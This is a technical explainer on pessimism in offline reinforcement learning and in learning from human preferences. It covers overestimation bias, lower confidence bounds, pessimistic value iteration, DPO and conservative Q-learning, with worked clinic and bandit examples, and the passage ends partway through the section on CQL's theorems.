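# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in learning from human preferences

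## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that brings in as much reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error: it acts, observes what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead work out a good decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions, without testing anything. This is useful in settings such as clinics and public roads, where trials are expensive and can do harm, but logs of past decisions already exist.

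A policy learned from a fixed dataset tends to favor actions whose estimated value is too high, and nothing in the learning procedure exposes the mistake before the policy is used. Pessimism is the common name for remedies that choose the policy using a deliberately low estimate of value, lowered most where data are scarce. A similar problem arises when developers train language models on human judgments about which of two responses is better.

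### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that the path leading to the current state makes no further difference.)

In a simple example, a clinic sees a patient once a month, and the patient is either ill or well. The clinic can give an ill patient drug A, which cures by the next month with probability 0.5, or drug B, which does so with probability 0.2. A well patient needs no treatment and, for simplicity, stays well permanently. The reward is 1 for a month spent well and 0 for a month spent ill.

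A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always give A" is a policy, and so is "give A nine times in ten". To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one brings, multiplying a reward t months ahead by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards for a patient who is well from now on add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. More generally, if rewards are at most 1 per step, their discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

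The Q-function of a policy gives the expected total of discounted future reward after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Under "always give A", the value of giving A to an ill patient satisfies

Q(ill, A) = 0.9 × [0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × Q(ill, A)],

so it is about 8.2. Giving B this month and A in every later month is worth about 7.7. A is the better drug, and always giving it is the optimal policy.

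Q appears on both sides of that equation because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. This relation is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Read as an instruction, it becomes the Bellman update for finding the best policy:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Starting from zeros, the first pass gives the well state a value of 1. The second raises that to 1.9 and gives Q(ill, A) its first positive value, 0.45. Value travels backward one month per pass. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so in the clinic an initial error of 10 shrinks to about 0.05 after fifty passes.

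All this assumes that the cure rates are known, but Q-learning does not need them. For each recorded step (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), it moves Q(s, a) a little toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target itself contains an estimate, so Q-learning updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training adjusts its weights to move its outputs toward the same targets. The target does not depend on who chose the recorded actions, so in principle Q-learning can learn from anybody's data.

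### What changes when the data are fixed

The policy that produced the dataset is called the behavior policy. Suppose that the clinic's doctors gave A in 998 recorded months of illness and B in only 2, and that both patients on B happened to recover. B's cure rate in the records is then 100 percent, and Q-learning computes a value of 9 for B. It computes about 8.6 for A, above the earlier 8.2, because the update assumes that a patient whom A fails to cure will get B the next month. B still has the higher value, so Q-learning learns a policy that gives B to everyone. The true value of that policy is 6.4, which is worse than the doctors' practice, although the records contain ample evidence of how well A works.

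The probability of two lucky recoveries on B is only 4 percent. But if the clinic has thirty rarely used drugs, each as weak as B and each tried twice, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 71 percent. Because the update takes the maximum over all drugs, it will then select one with a perfect record.

More data of the same kind may not help. Chen and colleagues describe two options whose rewards average 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains the worse option once and the better one in every other entry. Picking the option with the higher observed average selects the worse one at least 7.5 percent of the time, however large the dataset grows, because the estimate for the worse option still rests on a single noisy reward.

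The general name for this difficulty is distribution shift, which means that the learned policy would produce states and actions in different proportions from those in the dataset. Theorists measure the mismatch with coverage coefficients, which are ratios of probabilities. During training, the mismatch is in the actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the update only evaluates states in the dataset, but uses the values of actions that the learned policy prefers at those states. The Q-function has been fitted only to actions that the behavior policy took. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the policy is put into use and its actions lead to new states.

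An out-of-distribution action is one that is rare or absent in the dataset for a given state. A table of values contains no evidence about such an action. A neural network still estimates its value by extrapolating from the inputs it was trained on, and the estimate may be far too high or far too low. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They point out that the error need not be biased upward at first. The upward bias arises from taking the maximum over actions.

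### How a maximum turns noise into bias

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate of an action's value has independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.5, and Q-learning uses the largest as its estimate of the state's value. This overestimate grows with the number of actions, from about 0.56 with two to about 2.5 with a hundred.

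The effect does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m actions with equal true values and estimates whose errors average zero across the actions and have a mean square of C. They prove that the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least the square root of C/(m − 1), which is one third for ten actions and C = 1. This holds whatever the source of the errors, whether random rewards, a network too inflexible to fit the data, or one so flexible that its estimates vary widely between data points.

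Uniform overestimation would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but in practice the error is largest where data are thin, and bootstrapping then spreads it. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) bound the error after each update by the new error made in that update plus γ times the largest expected error carried over from the next state. Suppose every update adds an upward bias of 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The accumulated bias is 0.1 after one update, 0.199 after two and more than 6 after a hundred, and it levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. This is a hundred times the bias added by a single update and, when rewards are at most 1, a tenth of the largest value any policy could have.

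Ordinary, online reinforcement learning has the same bias, but new data can correct it. If the program overrates drug B, it prescribes B, most of the patients stay ill, and it lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an overestimate can even be useful there, because it leads the program to collect data where its estimates are most uncertain. However, the correction is slow and incomplete. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari video games, where the program keeps playing and gathering data. Its value estimates still ended consistently above the rewards it obtained, and in two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

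Their remedy was to use one set of estimates to select the best-looking action and a second set to supply its value, whereas the maximum uses the same set for both. If an action looks good in the first set only through luck, there is no particular reason to expect it to look good in the second. This separation is hard to achieve fully with neural networks. In the 2015 version, Double DQN, the second network is a delayed copy of the first, so the two share many of their errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions, each used to evaluate the actions selected by the other. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

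None of this removes the offline problem. A second network trained on the same records provides no more evidence about an untried drug than the first, and the final policy still picks the action with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must learn to hop forward. In one test, two programs used the same algorithm and trained on the same stream of data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another test, the dataset held a million steps taken by a trained expert. The learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

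Kumar and colleagues report a similar failure on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, again with expert data. The learned policy earned negative total reward while its Q-function predicted enormous positive values. Enlarging the dataset did not fix the problem, although it resembles overfitting, in which a model memorizes a small sample. As a safeguard, soft actor-critic, the algorithm in that experiment, normally trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two values, but this was evidently not cautious enough for expert data.

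### From human comparisons to a trained language model

A language model is also a policy. Its states are prompts and its actions are whole responses. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn a reward from human comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence, which begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses. The model produces two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one.

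To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

probability that y₁ beats y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 point wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points about 88 percent. Only differences count, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt changes nothing.

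The reward model is a network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the comparisons, where y₁ is the response that the person preferred. The trained model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of responses, and it has the same role as the learned Q-function in control.

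Next comes the search for a policy π that scores well. Developers do not maximize the learned reward alone. They subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model that training started from. The objective is

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with both averages taken over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets its price. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

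This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and putting the result back into the objective leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π_r. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

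Suppose the reference model gives one response 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the rare one a point higher. Under the formula, the optimal policy gives the rare response about 7 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 0.1. If the reward model added the extra point by mistake, the policy at β = 0.1 still gives the rare response almost every time.

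Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. The usual route is to approach the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the sum and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π_r and solve it for the reward:

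r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone, again with y₁ the preferred response:

−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

Minimizing the DPO loss over the recorded comparisons trains the language model directly. Each step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. The reward model is now implicit in the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Standard DPO is fully offline because it uses a fixed set of comparisons and collects no judgments on the new policy's responses.

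A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, which is the simplest case of taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If ten responses vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation, the winner's score will be about 2.2 points above the average response, but its true quality will be only about 1.1 points above. If the errors are twice as large, the winner's score rises to about 3.4 points above average, while the gain in true quality falls to about 0.7.

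Offline reinforcement learning and training on preferences thus run into the same problem. Both search for high scores, whether by taking a maximum inside an update, running a training algorithm or choosing among samples, and the highest scores are often overestimates. Larger errors make the top scores higher but less reliable.

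## Lower confidence bounds and what they guarantee

A simple remedy for overestimates is to subtract from each estimate a margin for its possible error. If the margin is large enough, the result is a lower confidence bound (LCB), which means the true value lies above it with high probability. Choosing the option with the highest LCB is the basic form of pessimism, and a short proof gives an upper limit on how much this rule can lose.

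### A choice between two arms

A bandit is a decision problem with one state and one step. The name comes from slot machines, and the actions are called arms. Suppose every pull gives a reward between 0 and 1. Arm A has 400 recorded pulls with an average reward of 0.8. Arm B has a true mean of 0.5, but its only recorded pull gave a reward of 1. A greedy rule, which takes the arm with the highest recorded average, picks B.

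Now subtract a penalty of √(2/N) from each average, where N is the number of recorded pulls:

A: 0.8 − √(2/400) ≈ 0.73

B: 1 − √(2/1) ≈ −0.41

The LCB rule picks A. B's lower bound of −0.41 gives no information about B, because rewards are never below 0. An arm that received the maximum reward on every pull would need 28 pulls for its lower bound to exceed A's.

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent payments between 0 and 1, the average exceeds the true mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting t = √(2/N) makes this bound exp(−4), about 2 percent, for every N. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a penalty of √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)) for K arms, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average is within its penalty of that arm's true mean. For two arms, √(2/N) corresponds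 to a δ of about 0.07. Because K appears only inside the logarithm, going from 2 arms to 2,000 at δ = 0.05 raises the penalty by about 60 percent.

For every dataset size N of at least 500, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit in which the best arm receives more than 90 percent of the pulls on average, yet the greedy rule has an expected loss of almost 0.3. The LCB rule's loss on such problems shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

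Pessimism can also lead the LCB rule to pass over a better arm. Suppose a third arm, C, always gives a reward of 1 and has 20 recorded pulls. Its bound is 1 − √(2/20) ≈ 0.68, so the rule still picks A and earns 0.2 less per pull, on average, than it would with C.

### The proof in three terms

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and V̂(π) the estimate used for choosing. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. In a bandit, each arm is a policy. To measure the loss, compare π̂ with any other policy π, the comparator. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give the argument in its simplest form. They split the loss into three terms:

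V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

This is an identity, because V̂(π) and V̂(π̂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen policy. If V̂ is a valid lower bound, that bracket is at most zero as well, which leaves

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V̂(π).

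The loss is therefore at most the gap between the comparator's true value and the lower bound on that value. Errors in the estimates of all other policies do not affect this limit, however large they are.

In the two-arm example, suppose A's true mean is also 0.8. With A as the comparator, the greedy rule's three bracketed terms are 0, −0.2 and 0.5, which sum to the true loss of 0.3. Only the overestimate of B is positive. Under the LCB rule, if every average is within its penalty of the true mean, A's true mean is at most 0.87 and the chosen arm's is at least 0.73, A's lower bound. The chosen arm is therefore at most 0.14 worse than A. With C as the comparator, the guaranteed maximum loss is 0.32 and the actual loss is 0.2.

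The lower bound must hold for the chosen policy, π̂. Because π̂ is not known in advance, the margins must be valid for all policies at once. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute the difficulty to what they call spurious correlation, which arises because the choice of π̂ depends on the same data as the errors in the estimates.

The proof does not depend on how V̂ was computed, so it also applies when the reward is a model of human preferences. The comparator also does not have to be optimal. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that when the data contain little information about the best policy, the guarantee can still be useful with a slightly worse comparator that the data cover well.

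### Without a lower bound, the worst-known policy matters

If V̂ is an ordinary estimate, the last bracket can be positive, and a guarantee has to allow for the largest overestimate of any policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that the loss relative to the best policy π* is at most

min over π of {[V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)]} + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)],

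and that no smaller bound of this kind holds in general. The minimum is small if there is one good policy whose estimate is not far too low. The maximum is small only if no policy at all has an estimate that is far too high.

Buckman and colleagues apply this to naive methods, which treat the dataset as an accurate picture of the environment. Let u(π) be a margin that, with high probability, exceeds the error in the estimate for π. The guarantee for a naive method contains the sum of u(π) for one good policy and the largest u(π) of any policy. Adding expert records to the dataset shrinks the margin for the expert's policy, but has little effect on the margins for the many policies that behave differently.

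Suppose we subtract α times the uncertainty from the estimates, with α from 0 to 1. The guarantee then contains (1 + α) times the margin on the good policy and (1 − α) times the largest margin. At α = 1, the worst-known policy no longer affects the guarantee, but the margin on the good policy is doubled. The best α is generally strictly between 0 and 1.

Buckman and colleagues argue that the worst-case bound often describes typical problems too. In most realistic tasks, bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them, so some bad policy will probably look best. This is a plausibility argument, and their experiments mostly support it. In a small gridworld, they varied the behavior policy from random to optimal. The naive method did well on data from a random policy and poorly on data from a nearly deterministic one, while the method with uncertainty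 penalties handled both.

They also tested neural networks on four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps per dataset. They had no usable uncertainty margin for a neural network, so they penalized distance from the behavior policy instead. This method imitated near-optimal players and improved on more random ones. In Freeway, however, at intermediate levels of randomness, the naive method played almost optimally and the pessimistic one barely beat imitation.

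Their theory suggests one reason a distance penalty can hold a method back. The penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible error everywhere, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. Even with unlimited data, a method that uses it may never find the optimal policy.

### Many steps: pessimistic value iteration

Because bootstrapping carries errors back from later steps, Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty at every step. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works back to the first. At step h, it

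1. estimates from the data the average of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) for each state s and action a, where V̂ₕ₊₁ is the value function from the step just processed;
2. subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a);
3. clips the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay;
4. picks the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result as V̂ₕ(s).

The penalties must exceed the errors of the estimates for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. Jin and colleagues prove that the policy's loss, compared with the optimal policy π*, is then at most

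2 × the sum over h of the average of Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that π* would visit. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. Poorly recorded actions that π* never takes do not enter the bound, although the algorithm has no idea what π* is.

The clinic from the previous section, with its 998 recorded months on drug A and two lucky ones on drug B, shows the effect. The value of the next month, after discounting, lies between 0 and 9, so a suitable penalty is 9 × √(2/N). This is 0.40 for A and 9 for B. Taking the value of a well patient as known, the pessimistic value of B is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. For A, the equation becomes

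Q(ill, A) = 0.9 × [0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × Q(ill, A)] − 0.40,

which gives about 7.4, against a true value of 8.2. The clinic keeps prescribing A. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a discounted version of the guarantee, in which a penalty t months ahead counts γ to the power t. Under "always give A", a patient who starts ill has about 1.8 discounted months of illness to expect, so the guaranteed loss is at most 2 × 0.40 × 1.8, or about 1.5. The actual loss is zero.

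Counting visits is no use when there are so many states that most appear once or never. Jin and colleagues therefore also treat a linear model. A vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, called features, describes each state and action, and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of it. The algorithm fits its estimates by regression and sets the penalty to

Γ(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), with Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded steps.

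The matrix Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps Λ invertible. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(N + λ), much like the one for bandits. When pairs share features, an action that does not appear in the data can still receive a small penalty if its features resemble those of actions that appear often.

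The scale β grows with d and H, and the theorem leaves a constant in β unspecified, so practitioners still have to tune β. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can have a loss below a fixed fraction of the same sum with β removed. Pessimism is close to optimal by this standard, though other rules may be as well.

### Coverage, and how fast the loss falls

To turn these sums into rates, theorists compare two distributions. One is the share of its time that policy π would spend on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted, written d^π(s, a). The other is the pair's share of the data, μ(s, a). The coverage coefficient of π is the largest ratio between them:

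C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If π spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 percent of the data, C^π is at least 10. In a bandit, the coefficient for an arm is 1 divided by its share of the pulls. If the recorded shares in the two-arm example match μ, the coefficient is about 1 for A and 401 for B.

Single-policy coverage means C^π is moderate for one comparator, usually the optimal policy, whose coefficient is written C*. All-policy coverage means C^π is moderate for every policy under consideration, which is far harder to meet. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and whatever the data distribution, some path has a coefficient of at least a million.

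Jiang and Xie compare guarantees for methods with and without pessimism. In both, the loss is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. C is the largest coefficient of any policy for ordinary value estimation, but only the comparator's coefficient for a pessimistic method. The number of records needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C, so reducing C from a million to 2 cuts that number by a factor of 500,000. The behavior policy always has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data a pessimistic method should do little worse than the policy that produced the records.

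Rashidinejad and colleagues studied how the rates change as the data approach expert demonstrations, in which every action is optimal and C* = 1. In the table, N is the number of records and S is the number of states, and the rates omit constants and logarithms. A contextual bandit has several states but only one decision in each, such as which treatment to give each type of patient.

| Problem | Loss of the LCB rule, at most | Best possible in the worst case |
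|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* of 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Bandit, C* between 1 and 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Many steps, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | S/((1 − γ)²N) + √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) |
| Many steps, larger C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | S/((1 − γ)²N) + √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) |

In the contextual bandit, the LCB rule adapts to the quality of the data without needing to know it in advance. With 10 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives a loss of about 0.033 at C* = 2 and 0.001 at C* = 1. When C* is close to 1, wrong actions are rare in the records, so the rule penalizes them heavily, and most of the remaining loss comes from states where the expert's action was never recorded. Ten times as much data then cuts the loss tenfold, compared with a factor of about 3 at C* = 2.

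The plain bandit is an exception when C* is below 2. The best arm then accounts for more than half of the pulls, so copying the most frequent choice is enough. With the best arm at 80 percent and 100 records, the expected loss of copying is below one in a billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the LCB penalty is optimal both in this range and at larger C*. However, copying is no longer enough when there are several states, because the wrong actions may be concentrated in a few of them. At C* = 1.2, copying can choose wrongly a fifth of the time, however large the dataset.

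In problems with many steps, when the data are far from expert quality, the LCB algorithm's guarantee requires more records than the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Rashidinejad and colleagues attribute this gap to the Hoeffding penalty and expect sharper methods to close it. A Hoeffding penalty depends only on the range of possible outcomes, whereas a Bernstein penalty depends mainly on their variance. If an arm gives a reward of 1 in one pull out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, the main part of its Bernstein penalty is about a fifth as large as its Hoeffding penalty. Pessimistic Q-learning uses the same kinds of penalty without first estimating transition probabilities. It subtracts a penalty from the target of each update, and the penalty shrinks as visits to that state and action accumulate.

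### A bound for every action or for the whole policy

Pessimistic value iteration puts a lower bound on the value of every action in every state. The three-term proof needs only a lower bound on each policy's overall value, which can be much tighter.

Suppose a treatment's benefit is θ₁ + θ₂x, where x is 1 for young patients, 0 for middle-aged ones and −1 for old ones. The records cover 100 middle-aged patients, 2 young and 2 old, so they determine θ₁ well but the effect of age, θ₂, poorly. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the linear penalty for treating a young patient is √(1/104 + 1/4) ≈ 0.51, and it is the same for an old one. In a population that is half young and half old, the per-action penalties of the policy "treat everyone" therefore average 0.51. But the age effect cancels in the policy's average benefit, which is θ₁, so a penalty on the average features is only √(1/104) ≈ 0.10.

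The difference comes from how each method treats the unknown parameters. Per-action bounds take the worst plausible θ₂ separately for each patient, low for the young and high for the old, even though θ₂ can't be both at once. A policy-level bound uses a confidence set, which contains all the parameter values that fit the data well enough, and gives each policy its lowest value under any single member of the set. Li and colleagues show that for elliptical sets like this one, the penalty on a policy's average features never exceeds the average of its per-action penalties.

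A policy-level bound is harder to construct when there are many steps. Jiang and Xie consider subtracting a margin based on C^π from each policy's estimated value. This would give the right guarantee, but C^π depends on which states the policy would reach, and we can't determine those without knowing the environment.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around this. For each policy π, they keep every candidate Q-function f that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation for π on the data. The lowest value that any of these functions gives π at the starting state s₀ is the policy's pessimistic value, and the algorithm returns the policy for which that value is highest:

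π̂ = the π that maximizes [min of f(s₀, π) over all f with E(f, π) ≤ ε].

Here f(s₀, π) is the average of f over the actions that π takes in s₀, and E(f, π) measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation. To compute E(f, π), Xie and colleagues take the average squared difference between f(s, a) and r + γf(s′, π), then subtract the squared error of a second function fitted to the same targets. They subtract it to estimate and remove the error due to chance, since even the true Q-function has a positive squared error if the next state is random. If ε is large enough to keep the true Q-function among the candidates, the minimum cannot exceed the policy's true value, and the three-term proof applies.

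This method also needs weaker assumptions about the candidate functions. It requires the Bellman update of any candidate to be at least approximately another candidate. Subtracting penalties from a function may put it outside the set of candidates, and the condition then does not cover its update. The linear model of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that the update of every function is linear in the features, even when the function itself is not.

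In that linear model, when there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' guarantee needs fewer records than Jin and colleagues' main result by a factor of order d, or roughly a hundredfold with 100 features. Bounding whole policies may not account for all of this reduction. Jin and colleagues show that using separate data for each step also removes a factor of √d from their penalty, although each step then has fewer records to learn from.

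Whether a policy-level bound is better also depends on the shape of the confidence set. Li and colleagues compare a ball, which limits the total squared error across all d parameters, with a box, which limits each parameter's error separately. In the simplest case, a table with one parameter for each state-action pair, the box reproduces the per-action LCB rule. The worst cases for different actions can then all occur together, so bounding the actions separately is no looser than bounding them jointly. Xie and colleagues' method corresponds to the ball, whose radius must grow with √d to contain the true parameters. For a policy that depends on only one of 100 equally well-recorded pairs, the ball gives a margin about ten times wider than the box does. Up to logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is never worse than the ball's. Bounding the whole policy therefore helps most when actions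 share parameters, as in the example of the treatment and age.

Policy-level bounds require more computation than per-action bounds. Per-action bounds let an algorithm pick the best action in each state separately, but a policy-level penalty depends on all the choices together. In the example, treating the old as well as the young lowered the penalty because the errors offset each other. With 30 states and two actions, there are about a billion deterministic policies to compare.

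Xie and colleagues offer a practical substitute that improves one policy step by step. In each round, it searches for a Q-function that gives the current policy a low value while roughly satisfying the Bellman equation, then shifts probability toward actions with high values under this function. The final policy is to pick one round at random and follow that round's policy throughout.

The practical version has a weaker guarantee than the exact method. The exact method's loss falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as much data. The practical version's loss falls as n^(−1/5) in general, which requires 32 times as much data, and as n^(−1/3) in the linear case, which requires 8 times as much. Each round is a standard quadratic optimization with linear functions, but with neural networks it requires minimizing over one network and maximizing over another, and training is not guaranteed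 to find the solution.

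## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes a neural network's value estimates pessimistic without a confidence set or a second, opposing network. Kumar and colleagues introduced it in 2020, adding two terms to the ordinary training loss for a Q-function. One lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors, and the other raises the values of actions in the dataset. CQL adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and needs no separate model of the behavior policy.

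### The loss

CQL alternates between fitting a Q-function and improving the policy π. In each round, it looks for the Q that minimizes

α × [average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ × average of [Q(s, a) − target]².

All the averages are taken over states from the dataset. The target is r + γQ̂(s′, a′), where Q̂ is the Q-function from the previous round and a′ is an action that π chooses in the next state s′.

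The squared term is the ordinary loss, the Bellman error. It pulls the values of recorded actions toward their targets but does not directly limit the values of other actions. The lowering term, the average over the policy's actions, reduces values where overestimates are most likely. The raising term, the average over recorded actions, cancels this reduction wherever the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the data. The constant α sets the strength of both terms.

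### One update in a table of values

In a table, each entry can change independently, so we can minimize the loss one state at a time. Let π_b(a | s) be the behavior policy's probability of action a, estimated by the action's share of the records for state s. Let T(s, a) be the average target for that action. Up to a constant, the loss for state s is

α Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − α Σ π_b(a | s) Q(s, a) + ½ Σ π_b(a | s) [Q(s, a) − T(s, a)]²,

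where each sum runs over the actions. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(s, a) is zero:

α π(a | s) − α π_b(a | s) + π_b(a | s) [Q(s, a) − T(s, a)] = 0.

Dividing by π_b(a | s) gives the new value:

Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α [π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1].

The ratio appears because the strength of the lowering term doesn't depend on how often an action appears in the data, while the Bellman error pulls a rare action's value back toward its target only weakly. If the action never appears, nothing pulls its value back, and with Q-values stored in a table it would fall without limit.

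Suppose the behavior policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the learned policy takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 1. The common action's value ends up 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78 above its target, and the rare action's value ends up 0.8/0.1 − 1 = 7 below. Averaged over the learned policy's choices, the change is 0.2 × 0.78 − 0.8 × 7 ≈ −5.44. Averaged over the behavior policy's choices, it is 0.9 × 0.78 − 0.1 × 7 = 0, so the update does not change the behavior policy's estimated value.

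The reduction of 5.44 is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is

χ²(π, π_b) = Σ π(a | s) [π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1] = Σ [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)]² / π_b(a | s).

The first expression is the ratio of probabilities, averaged under the learned policy, minus 1. The second shows that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policies agree. In the example, the divergence is 0.49/0.9 + 0.49/0.1 ≈ 5.44.

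The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the same ratio, so rare actions increase it much less. In this example it is about 1.4. If the behavior policy took the rare action 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the KL divergence would rise to about 3.2 and the chi-squared divergence to about 63.

When there are many steps, each reduction also lowers the targets of earlier steps. If the divergence were 5.44 in every state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the policy's value would fall by about 54 in total. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest conservative value maximizes the return estimated from the records minus α times the discounted sum of chi-squared divergences in the states it visits. When values are stored in a table, CQL therefore in effect penalizes the policy for its distance from the behavior policy, although the algorithm changes only the values.

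### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems state when the learned values are lower bounds. Both assume a table of values, bounded rewards, a fixed policy π, and a behavior policy that gives every action nonzero probability in every recorded state. They also assume that, with high probability, the error of one update computed from n records of an action is at most a constant times 1/√n.

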